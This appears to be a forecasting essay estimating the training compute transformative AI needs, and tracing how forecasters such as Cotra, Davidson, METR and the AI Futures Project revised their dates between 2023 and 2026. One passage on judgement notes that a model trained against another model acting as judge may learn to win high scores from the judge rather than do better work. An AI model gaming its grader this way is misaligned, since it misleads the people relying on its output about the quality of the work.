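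### Work that a program can check

The most obvious advantage some tasks have is that they can be checked automatically. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written in early 2026, explains that checking helps during a task as well as in training, because the model can test its own work and can usually recover from its mistakes. The post estimates that the 50% time horizon on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, and possibly more than 100 times.

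In its author's trials, AI did 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work on large software projects, but only a few days' to slightly over a week's worth on an AI research task. Both kinds of work were easy to check, but on the research task the AI was poor at finding good ideas and deciding which ones to pursue. Being easy to check is therefore not enough for AI to do well on a task, though the Unique Games proof shows that AI can sometimes be highly original when its work is easy to check.

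These differences can be roughly converted into compute. If time horizons double every four months and effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 20-fold difference in horizon (4.3 doublings) equals 1.4 orders of magnitude of effective compute. In the other direction, Redwood Research put horizons on ordinary tasks inside AI companies at a third to a half of those on METR's tasks, and Naam's gap was as large as 41-fold at the stricter 80% success rate. These gaps add 0.3 to 1.8 orders of magnitude. Software work alone would then span roughly two to three orders of magnitude, so four seems small for the gap between the easiest fifth of all cognitive work and the hardest tasks.

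In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. All three also worked on the study with the two rejected papers. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability.

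Some evidence suggests that the gap is growing. According to Naam, the time horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's benchmark predicted. Newsroom America reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November tests. But Claude's progress in Anthropic's experiment on difficult research decisions suggests that judgment is improving too.

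The gap between two time horizons can grow in hours without growing in effective compute. For example, if both horizons double every four months and one is 17 months behind the other, the difference in hours also doubles every four months, while the difference in effective compute stays at 1.4 orders of magnitude. The compute requirement is higher than current trends suggest only if open-ended work improves less with each tenfold increase in compute.

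Redwood Research suspects that judgment outside heavily trained areas improves mainly through pretraining, which has perhaps advanced a third to half as fast as AI overall. Kokotajlo's inputs imply that an Automated Coder needs 1.8 orders of magnitude more effective compute than the mid-2026 frontier. If research judgment has as far to go as coding but improves at that slower rate, it needs 3.6 to 5.4 orders of magnitude more, for a total of 2e33 to 1e35 eFLOP.

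### Is it enough to automate AI research?

If AI transforms the world by speeding up AI research, many of these weaknesses don't affect the estimate, since a model that miscounts coffee mugs may still write excellent training code. The compute needed for transformative AI is then the most that any task in AI research requires.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR's assessment of Anthropic as evidence that this point is near. METR estimated that the company's progress had doubled in speed, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, and observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away.

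However, the evidence for the doubling is progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index and on well-specified tasks, so we can infer little from it about whether AI can choose what to research. Both failed research tests were in AI research, so narrowing the target to that field removes the problem with pictures but not the problem with judgment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also rates the company's July models unevenly, as "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk but below that level for AI self-improvement.

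Partial automation might still be enough. Redwood Research thinks a lot of current progress comes from fairly unexciting research, so very fast AI engineers with mediocre judgment could help a great deal if people supplied the ideas. Under Davidson's basic formula, automating four fifths of research makes it at least five times as fast.

The speed-ups seen by spring 2026 were much smaller. In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt estimated that AI's 1.6-fold boost to engineering made overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain was smaller because engineering is only part of the work, experiments need computing power, and some progress comes from larger training runs. A bigger speed-up would let developers reach the hardest threshold sooner, but it wouldn't lower that threshold in 2020 terms.

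### How quickly do weak spots disappear?

A more optimistic view is that developers can fix each weakness with targeted training once they know about it. Some weaknesses have shrunk quickly. In six months, the best models went from struggling to win the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty, according to *The Epoch Brief* of October 23.

Vision is improving too. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) includes tasks such as counting the separate regions in a picture. People scored 96.1%, and the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. By November, results were more mixed. On *FlowBench* (2026) questions about the relative positions of objects, GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% and people scored 87.2%, though they answered different subsets of the questions. On the vision questions in Humanity's First Exam, consistency rose from 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra to 90.2%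 for GPT-6.2 Astra. These tests differ from the July exam, so they don't show that the newer models would pass it, and OpenAI hasn't said whether targeted training produced the gain.

Longer reasoning improves some abilities much more than others. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3 on vision. The amount of training compute that inference compute can replace therefore also varies by task, and forecasters shouldn't assume that longer reasoning will make up for every weakness.

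All these examples have answers that are easy to check, and developers can produce games and labelled pictures in huge numbers. They can't produce nearly as many examples for research judgment, because feedback on it is so slow. Targeted training also requires someone to notice the weakness and build the exercises, which takes little compute but a lot of human effort if there are thousands of weaknesses to fix.

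For AI that can do all cognitive work, it seems reasonable to apply about half of the surprise on easy tasks to the hardest ones, as in the calculation that gave 6e34. Success on open-ended work would be the best reason to apply more. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with newer models and more papers. If the original authors started accepting the results, it would suggest the highest thresholds are lower than they now appear.

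## Could the current approach fall short at any feasible amount of compute?

Targeted training can fix a weakness only if the training method can teach the missing ability. Every estimate so far assumes that it can. Davidson explicitly assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AI to perform all cognitive tasks using the ideas of 2020, and that later research only reduces that amount. His framework leaves out the discovery of a new kind of algorithm.

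### The probability reserved for failure

Cotra gave a 10% probability to the hypothesis that transformative AI needs more compute than any of her anchors predicts. Davidson cut this to 4% in his simulations. The table shows that this choice has a large effect on the median. It uses the earlier bell-curve approximation of Cotra's distribution and keeps the relative weights of her other hypotheses fixed.

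| Weight on "not enough" | Overall median (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) |
|---|---|
| 4% | 5e34 |
| 10% | 1.6e35 |
| 25% | 6e36 |
| 40% | 5e39 |
| 50% or more | no finite median |

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, puts the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50%, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. His estimate doesn't imply that the current approach would fall short at every feasible amount of compute, since a missing idea might only reduce the compute needed for training.

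If the premise fails, Cotra's forecast predicts no transformative AI this century. METR's simple model never reaches full automation in any case, while the AI Futures Model by default always reaches it eventually.

A finite compute requirement can also be too large to meet. Cotra's forecast gave a 78% chance of transformative AI by 2100, according to Epoch AI. Of the remaining 22 percentage points, 10 come from the "not enough" hypothesis. The other 12 come from requirements that her anchors allow but that nobody could afford by 2100, given her limits on spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress.

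### Three abilities that scale might not supply

The most discussed gap is the lack of continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience after deployment. A language model's parameters stop changing when training ends. The model can still use its current context and keep notes, but notes store facts more easily than skill. An employee who has spent six months on a project has a feel for what works there that a model relying on notes may never develop. If valuable work depends on that feel, a larger training run won't help, because the relevant experience doesn't exist until after the run.

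In a comment on *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2025), Vladimir Nesov thought this gap alone kept current models from being general intelligences. He doubted in-context learning would close it at any affordable scale. But he thought some form of continued training after deployment probably wouldn't need more compute. He also thought nobody knew how hard such training would be to develop, because people had only recently recognised the problem as important.

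GPT-6.2 Astra can now work out an unfamiliar game within a session, and models can finish some tasks that take people a week, so a lot of work needs less lasting learning than one might think. But neither METR's tasks nor ARC-AGI-3's short games test whether a model gets better at a job over several months.

Learning from few examples is a separate problem. The Transformer article's writer passed her driving test after about 50 hours of supervised practice, or perhaps 1,500 miles. Waymo's driving model has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a teenager starts with 16 years of seeing and moving, and Waymo has to handle rare emergencies that most learners never meet. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, suggests in the same article that people may be better only at learning what matters in the human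 world, not at learning in general.

Inefficient learning matters less when examples are quick and cheap to collect. Every copy of a model benefits from the same training, so a developer can justify training it on thousands of lifetimes of text. Inefficient learning becomes an obstacle when each example takes months or a lot of money to obtain, as with drug trials or running a company, because more chips don't produce more examples.

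The remaining candidate for a shortfall is judgement about work that no program can check. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and without an automatic one, developers have to pay experts, who are slow, or use another model as the judge, which may train the model to get high scores from the judge rather than do better work. People also cope when it's unclear which of their actions led to a good result.

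The strongest evidence that poor judgement is a real obstacle is that the original researchers rejected the two AI-written papers and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But Claude got markedly better at choosing the next research step in five months. Judgement may improve with scale, only more slowly than coding does. In that case, transformative AI would need more compute, but still a finite amount.

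### What the sceptics claim

Some well-known researchers have left large AI companies because they expect scaling to fall short. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants models that predict an abstract summary of what will happen next, instead of every word or pixel, and that learn from the consequences of their actions. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, wants systems that learn from their own experience without imitating people. His AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without studying human games.

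LeCun's argument depends partly on whether predicting text produces a sound model of the world. Transformer describes two experiments with conflicting results. Researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board, and found a representation of the board inside it. Others trained models to give almost flawless driving directions in New York and found an internal map full of impossible routes. A model can evidently predict well with or without an accurate internal map, but an inaccurate one is likely to fail when a driver has to leave the usual route.

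Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, doubts that language models alone can produce truly new ideas, because they recombine what they have stored. His company combines language models with symbolic reasoning. It reports that its system proposed a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing when asked for a sheet that was strong, flexible and light. But Claude Opus 4.8 proposed something similar when the journalist and her editor gave it the same problem, and scientists had been publishing on such lattices for decades. So the example doesn't show that the symbolic part was necessary. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is harder to reconcile with Cao's view, because it includes a new construction.

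In a survey covered by Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, 76% of the scientists said that scaling up language models was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve artificial general intelligence. But someone could agree with them and still expect transformative AI to come from combining language models with new training methods, which is how developers have made much of their recent progress.

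Thane Ruthenis, a LessWrong commenter, accepts that progress is rapid but doesn't think language models will scale to general intelligence. Replying to Zvi in September 2025, he said that using o3 for mathematics and Claude Opus 4.1 for programming had made him surer of this than ever. He compares language models to an enormous flowchart that lists the right response to every situation. He argues that the flowchart would behave exactly like a general intelligence given unlimited computing power, but that the imitation gets worse quickly with less, because the flowchart lacks the compact method that makes intelligence general.

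His historical example is Cyc, a project that spent $200 million and 2,000 person-years writing down common-sense knowledge in the hope that the system would eventually start learning by itself. He thinks AI companies are repeating this when they pay experts to write worked examples for one field after another.

Ruthenis thinks a language model running on a computer the size of Jupiter could probably be transformative, but that compute will run out long before reaching that scale. He still gave about a 20% chance to a group of outcomes in which language models scale to something transformative or catastrophic. His test was whether METR's trend would hold for tasks longer than a month, in which case he thought models might become transformative within the decade. Going from a work week to a work month takes two doublings, or about seven months at the recent pace. Passing this test wouldn't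 prove that the models are "really" intelligent, but the compute requirement doesn't depend on whether they are.

### Does a record of broken limits help?

The usual reply to sceptics is that people have been announcing limits since 2020 and models keep overcoming them. Models have learned to reason through long problems, play unfamiliar games and prove open conjectures. Suppose, for illustration, that developers have overcome ten alleged limits out of ten. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to extrapolate from a run of successes, the chance that they overcome the next one is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92%. If transformative AI requires overcoming five more, the chance that they overcome all five is 11/16, or 69%.

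AI's record of overcoming proposed limits is imperfect, and a selection effect makes it look better than it is. One of Cotra's tests, doing well on language after reading only as much as a person does, has gone unmet since 2022. The selection effect arises because people build benchmarks around tasks they can score easily, and developers can train on those tasks. A limit on work that benchmarks don't score could last for years without appearing in the record.

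Researchers overcame some of the limits with new methods, such as the reinforcement learning behind o3. The record is therefore better evidence that researchers find ways around obstacles than that 2020 methods would have been enough with more compute. Mowshowitz says that a projection of AI progress already includes the discovery of new methods. He quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who notes that chip density grew exponentially for 60 years through a series of technologies, each taking over as an older one reached its limits.

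### Counting a method nobody has invented

Cotra distinguished steady algorithmic improvement from a "breakthrough" that takes training from impossible, or astronomically expensive, to feasible. If an old method needs 1e36 FLOP and a new one needs 1e28, the efficiency gain is a factor of 1e8, and the requirement in 2020 terms remains 1e36. But if the old method would fail at every scale, no finite multiplier can describe the gain.

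*Bio Anchors*, Scott Alexander's review of the dispute between Cotra and Yudkowsky, gives an example of how hard it can be to tell these cases apart. If algorithmic progress is smooth, the technology of 2006 should have been able to produce a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program from a decade later. But in 2006 researchers were only starting to learn how to train deep networks, so without further improvement in methods, even a million times the compute might have achieved nothing.

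Davidson's definition softens this by giving the experts two to five years to experiment. Researchers in 2006 with that much compute might have discovered deep learning. By the same reasoning, the training behind o1, which appeared four years after 2020, arguably counts as one of the 2020 methods, but a solution to continual learning that researchers still haven't found in late 2026 probably doesn't.

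A forecaster who takes the possibility of failure seriously needs a second term:

P(transformative AI by year t) = (1 − q) × P(R ≤ C) + q × P(a new method arrives by t and is affordable)

Here q is the probability that current methods fail at every scale, R is the compute they need otherwise, and C is the effective compute available in year t. Cotra's forecast in effect sets the second term to zero.

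Yudkowsky thought that was backwards. He expected timelines to be shorter than Cotra's, either because deep learning would succeed early or because researchers would find something better while waiting for it, according to Astral Codex Ten. In early 2026 Alexander judged that no such paradigm shift had occurred and that deep learning was succeeding early. He considers the reasoning models of 2024 a kink in the trend, too small to be the kind of insight he thought Yudkowsky was predicting. For estimating the compute requirement, that seems fair if reasoning improved performance about as much as ten times more training compute would have, as some benchmarks suggest. It's less clear if no amount of 2020-style pretraining could have matched o3.

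Alexander's later essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* estimates how soon a real shift might come. He uses Lindy's Law, under which something that has lasted *a* years has probability *a*/(*a* + *t*) of lasting another *t* years. The transformer had led the field for nine years, so this gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance is 25% within about five years and 50% within about sixteen.

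The answer depends heavily on how fundamental the change must be. If AI needs something as new as neural networks were in the 1950s, the same formula gives a 25% chance of it arriving within a little over 20 years. The formula also estimates only when some advance will arrive, and that advance may not supply the missing ability. Alexander's stronger argument is that the transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT mainly because developers had to scale it up, whereas the chips for the next method already exist.

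A different approach might need very little compute. *Foom & Doom 1*, by Steven Byrnes, argues that a different kind of AI could go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. If so, the training runs of 2023 to 2026 provide almost no evidence about how much compute transformative AI needs.

A hybrid would be harder to classify. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus imagines a general AI that is half language model and half symbolic system, and notes that both camps could claim victory. Who gets the credit doesn't affect the compute requirement. If training the language model takes nearly all the FLOP, the requirement can still be expressed in the same units as before.

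### When data runs out first

Davidson's model leaves out data and training environments, and he notes that high-quality data, unlike compute, wasn't already doubling every one to three years. The scaling law behind the Direct Approach shows what a shortage would do. If developers can get at most D_max tokens, then however large the model becomes:

prediction error ≥ E + B/D_max^β

In DeepMind's fit, β is about 0.28, so halving the last term takes about 12 times as much text. Past a certain point, using extra compute to train a bigger model brings almost no improvement.

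Cotra's brain-sized model needs 6.5e14 data points, about 40 times the text that Llama 3.1 learned from, or nearly 400 times under the Chinchilla rule. Her long-horizon anchor requires far more experience, because each data point lasts about a year. If the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived (Epoch AI's figure) had all reached 32, they would have accumulated about 3e12 years of experience, a two-hundredth of what the anchor requires.

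Developers can use compute to make up for a shortage of data by having models practise on millions of programming problems or simulated games. Companies also build copies of popular websites for agents to practise on. But if a skill can't be checked automatically or simulated realistically, someone has to collect the data in the real world. Startups working on models of the physical world already pay people to film themselves doing housework. Whether such skills require 1e33 or 1e36 FLOP makes little difference to when AI acquires them, because that depends mainly on how long it takes to gather the data. More efficient learning would remove this limit as well as the earlier one.

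### How much probability should move?

In the earlier calculation, the weight on "not enough" rose from 10% to between 11% and 13% because training runs so far have not produced transformative AI. The models' successes on week-long software tasks and original proofs are evidence for a lower weight, since they are more likely if current methods can produce transformative AI than if those methods are about to stall. For AI that automates AI research, a likelihood ratio of two seems reasonable, which lowers a 12% weight to about 6%. For AI that can do all cognitive work, the evidence on lasting learning and judgement roughly cancels those successes, so the weight can stay at 12%.

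The 12 percentage points that Cotra's forecast assigned to unaffordable compute requirements should shrink in both cases. She capped algorithmic gains at one to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor, and the 2026 frontier implies that developers have already gained 1.8 to 4.3. In the bell-curve approximation, her 78% probability that a feasible amount of compute is enough this century corresponds to a ceiling of about 3e40 eFLOP by 2100. Raising that ceiling by two orders of magnitude puts another six points of probability below it. The total probability that no feasible amount is enough then falls from 22% to about 12% for automating AI research, and to about 18% for all cognitive work.

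## How did forecasting groups revise their estimates between 2023 and 2026?

Since 2023, forecasters have published many new dates for powerful AI but hardly any new compute requirements. Forecasters can change a date because they revise the compute requirement or because effective compute grows faster or slower than they expected.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested Cotra's supply assumptions in 2022 with a tournament for 89 experts on existential risk and 80 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier contests. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, put the superforecasters' median predictions for chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress into Cotra's model and kept Cotra's estimate of the compute required.

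Epoch AI based its 2023 Direct Approach on scaling laws, but returned to brain-based estimates in 2025 with a model called GATE. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE sets the compute requirement using Cotra's method and, like Davidson's model, simulates how automating AI research makes transformative AI arrive sooner.

| Forecaster and date | Bar | Requirement (FLOP) | Base year | Resulting date |
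|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | about 1e35 | 2020 | 2050 |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Transformative AI | 3e29 | 2020 | 2029 |
| Cotra, August 2022 | AI that automates AI research | lower, no figure | 2020 | 2040 |
| Superforecasters' inputs, 2022 | Transformative AI | Cotra's, unchanged | 2020 | 35% by 2070, 60% by 2100 |
| Davidson, 2023 | All cognitive tasks | 1e36 | 2022 in the interactive model, 2020 in the written report | 2043 |
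| Epoch AI, Direct Approach, 2023 | Writing that passes for an expert's | 1e30 to 1e35 (Barnett's range) | 2022 | 2036 |
| Crox, early 2025 | All cognitive tasks | 2e32 | 2022 | 2028 |
| Epoch AI, GATE, 2025 | AI that can do almost everything | by Cotra's method | – | 2034 |
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | none | – | 2027 to 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Automated Coder | none | – | late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) |
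| METR, February 2026 | More than 99% of AI research | none | – | 2032 |
| Cotra, March 2026 | All AI research | none | – | 10% by the end of 2026 |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder | none | – | mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder | none | – | October 2027 (Kokotajlo's uplift inputs) |

"None" marks a forecast that gives a date but no figure for training compute. The models behind some of these forecasts do imply a figure. With 2020 algorithms, it is roughly 2e31 FLOP for Kokotajlo's Automated Coder of August 2026 and 2e35 FLOP for METR's 99%. The Direct Approach's estimate of 2036 comes from default inputs that extend past trends. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* notes that these inputs don't represent the overall view of Epoch AI's staff.

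Kokotajlo's median of 3e29 eFLOP is the only figure in the table that the 2026 frontier has plausibly reached. If efficiency has tripled every year, the frontier is at about 4e29 eFLOP in 2020 terms. Passing his median doesn't refute his forecast, since he put half of his probability above it.

In 2023 he put the same number into Davidson's model, along with a smaller effective FLOP gap and higher returns to software research. In the resulting forecast, AI automated 4% of AI research in 2024 and 32% in 2026. Crox's later estimate for 2024 was 2.5%, and Anthropic's for August 2026 was 26%. Anthropic's measure differs from Davidson's, so the match may be partly luck, but with Davidson's own inputs the model would have forecast that automation wouldn't start by 2026.

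### How far supply outran the forecasts

Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the error to algorithmic efficiency, which Cotra and Davidson expected to improve by 30% a year but which tripled annually. Without these efficiency gains, they expected physical compute to grow about 2.8-fold a year, and it grew 3.6-fold. Algorithmic progress therefore accounts for about three quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude. Their forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, but neither forecaster had allowed for longer training runs. Over five years, the combined error makes effective compute more than 200 times larger than they expected.

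The studies Cotra relied on found that the compute needed for a fixed task halved every 13 to 36 months. She deliberately assumed a slower rate for a transformative model, reasoning that the studied tasks had simple benchmarks that many researchers could work on directly, whereas nobody could measure progress towards a transformative one. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Alexander attributes the error in her estimate to the main study's use of an easy task, on which researchers had already found most of the gains. Progress can look ten times faster on hard tasks.

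The superforecasters were further off, at least on spending. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), one participant compares their forecasts with Cotra's prediction of a $1 billion training run by 2025. The superforecasters predicted that the largest run would cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours would cost about $500 million, which is half of Cotra's figure and more than the superforecasters expected for 2050.

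With their inputs, Cotra's model gives a median in the late 2080s. The same compute requirement is therefore consistent with dates more than 30 years apart.

But supply explains only part of the superforecasters' scepticism. Their inputs implied a 60% chance that enough compute for transformative AI would be affordable by 2100, yet they gave only a 2.75% chance of economic growth above 15% a year by then, compared with the experts' 19%. Cotra associated transformative AI with growth of about 30% a year. So the superforecasters must have thought that transformative AI would take more compute than she estimated, that compute wouldn't be enough, or that something would stop AI from raising growth that much.

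### Dividing the change between supply and requirement

Alexander says that putting the observed growth rates into Davidson's model moves its date to 2030, which suggests that supply explains everything. Crox, who did the calculation, had also lowered the requirement, and his 2030 is an average over scenarios that include both changes. His breakdown of the central case gives supply a smaller role:

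| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | 2034 |
| Requirement lowered from 1e36 to 2e32 | 2032 |
| Both | 2028 |

The starting date is 2040 instead of 2043 because Crox used Davidson's best guess for each input, while 2043 is the median over many simulated combinations of inputs.

Separately, the two changes bring the forecast date forward by six and eight years, but together they bring it forward by only 12. When effective compute grows quickly, each order of magnitude takes less time, so removing 3.7 of them from the requirement saves less time. The lower requirement moved the date at least as much as faster growth did, but it has weaker support because it depends on Crox's guess about the models of 2024, whereas Epoch AI measured the growth rates.

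### Why the AI Futures Project went later, then earlier

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model it had published with *AI 2027* that April. With Lifland's inputs, the forecast for a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The group itemised the five years:

| Change | Delay | Source of the change |
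|---|---|---|
| New inputs for how time horizons grow | 1 year | 0.6 years from slower progress than expected at 80% success, the rest mostly judgement |
| Less help from AI before the milestone | 2 years | Modelling |
| Slower expected growth in compute and staff | 1 year | New forecast of supply |
| Counting the compute that experiments need | 1 year | Modelling |

Clear evidence from AI's performance thus accounts for about an eighth of the delay. That evidence came only from horizons at 80% success, though Claude Opus 4.5 had recently done well at 50%. The biggest correction was for diminishing returns. As software improves, further improvements get harder to find, which absorbs some of any extra research effort. The April model instead implied that if AI doubled the speed of software research, efficiency would improve twice as fast forever. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much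 early AI systems would help.

Only the first row is about the compute requirement. The other four years come from estimates of how quickly developers would gain effective compute, so the December forecast doesn't imply that automated coding takes far more compute.

At the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to 2035. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) points out that several newspapers exaggerated the revision by comparing 2027, which had been the group's single most likely year, with a median from the new model.

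New evidence played a much larger role when forecasts shortened in April 2026. METR had measured new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and its enlarged task suite showed time horizons growing faster than the old suite had. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change was a judgement about the requirement, though new evidence prompted it.

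Kokotajlo shortened both the time horizon he requires and his estimate of how long horizons take to double, and both changes can lower the compute requirement. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 80% success was first measured at 27 minutes. Counting 2,000 working hours a year, steady doubling from there takes 6.3 years to reach a three-year horizon at the old rate, and four years to reach a one-year horizon at the new rate. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that 2.3-year difference lowers his requirement by a little over two orders of magnitude. His date moved by less, about a year and a half, partly because he expects doublings to get easier. If horizons were growing faster only because effective compute was, the faster doubling changes the date but not the requirement.

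By August the group's forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier, even though it had added methods based on coding uplift and revenue. Real progress was running at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, compared with about 65% in the spring, though the group had dropped some old predictions from the comparison. It also clarified that its dates assume development goes as fast as technically feasible. Some members had assumed this all along, but the group's documentation had implied that the dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, so the August dates may not be fully comparable with the earlier ones.

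### Did social pressure set the medians?

A reader of Alexander's review doubted that one bad input explained Cotra's late date. The reader suggested that social pressure may have largely fixed her answer in advance, and that she would have offset a higher figure for algorithmic progress by adjusting something else. The reader noted that her 2022 revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her, and that she had attributed it more to thinking and conversation than to events in the world.

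Alexander replied that he had considered this and now believed it less. Cotra had used the only suitable study of algorithmic progress available at the time, and most of her other inputs turned out roughly right. He said that even if she had rounded the study's figure up instead of down, her date would still have been far too late.

That last claim is only half right. If she had used the fastest rate in her sources, a halving every 13 months, effective compute would have grown about 5.3-fold a year, and the twelve orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and 1e35 FLOP would have taken until about 2037. Her own rate gives 2042 and the observed rate gives 2032, so her decision to round down accounts for about half the error. She did, however, publish her reasons and invite readers to change the number.

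Yudkowsky makes a broader charge against Open Philanthropy, which employed Cotra and funded much of the field. He argues that the organisation worked from a median forecast of 30 years, and that people who depended on its money learned what it wanted to hear. Several people who had worked with it agreed about the 30-year median but disputed the rest. Karnofsky, who ran its AI work until 2022, replied that he had given transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 and at least a 10% chance by 2036, and that the 10% was enough to justify urgent action. He now thinks the chance that it arrives by about 2031 is more than 50%.

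The history of Davidson's model also counts against the charge. An engineer who worked on it says that the basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021 and that the report was essentially finished before ChatGPT's release changed the public mood. Open Philanthropy was therefore developing a forecast of shorter timelines while long timelines were still respectable. The superforecasters' spending forecasts were far below Cotra's, which suggests that they weren't simply trying to please the funder either. Yudkowsky suspects that they sensed which kind of disagreement would be welcome, but by that reasoning almost any forecast could count as evidence of pressure.

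The forecasters' own records provide better evidence that the people around them influence their estimates. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021, when he discounted short forecasts because he thought people in AI safety were biased towards them. It fell from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, which he attributes at least partly to spending time around people who expected AI sooner. Another participant in the Yudkowsky discussion recalls a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but wanted this kept confidential, because they feared that saying so would draw others into building AI.

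Moods can also change much faster than the evidence. Wiblin describes how observers treated GPT-5 as a flop in 2025, although it was on trend, then became excited about coding agents within months. The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved later and earlier at roughly the same times, but for the December revision, at least, the public list of changes shows that most of the delay came from correcting the model.

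Publishing a forecast's inputs is a good defence against pressure when those inputs can later be measured. Growth in spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency all became measurable within five years, which is how Crox found the error. Nobody can check in the same way whether the medium-horizon anchor deserved 30% of the weight. If pressure did shape the early forecasts, it could most easily have affected the estimate of compute required.

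Kokotajlo's experience shows how hard it is to separate a model's results from its user's intuitions. His median was about 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 that November, after he had replaced the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet with his own. Yudkowsky asked why anyone should trust a method that can produce whichever of those dates its user wants. Kokotajlo answered that he thought working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he couldn't be sure, and that intuitions are still central to his forecasts.

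### Who still starts from the brain?

GATE and Davidson's original model both use a biological endpoint. Crox replaced Davidson's endpoint with one inferred from recent models, and the Direct Approach never based its estimate on the brain.

The AI Futures Project and METR have dropped the biological requirement from their models. In 2020 AI systems were too far from doing a professional's job for anyone to extend a trend in their abilities to that point. By 2025 such trends existed, and the AI Futures Project considered them better evidence. It doesn't regard the older approach as a failure. Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, used brain comparisons around 2001 to put a 50% chance on human-level AI by 2028, and Ray Kurzweil similarly arrived at 2029. The group thinks both forecasts have held up well compared with what most of their contemporaries would have said. Moravec's record is less impressive,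 since he first predicted 2010 and later 2040.

Cotra now uses METR's measurements too. In March 2026 she put a 10% chance on AI fully automating AI research that year, meaning that a leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. She thought this was much more likely within three to five years. She gave no FLOP figure, but part of her reasoning is relevant to the horizon lengths that dominated her 2020 estimate. She now argues that very few tasks inherently take a year. Most big software projects can be divided into pieces that take a few weeks, so AI that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might be able to make continued progress on a project of any size, with some copies managing others.

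She doubts this will work completely, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly could take two months. If it mostly works, a transformative model would need much less training on year-long tasks than the long-horizon anchor assumes. But dividing up the work doesn't address her original reason for long horizons, which was the need to learn new skills efficiently.
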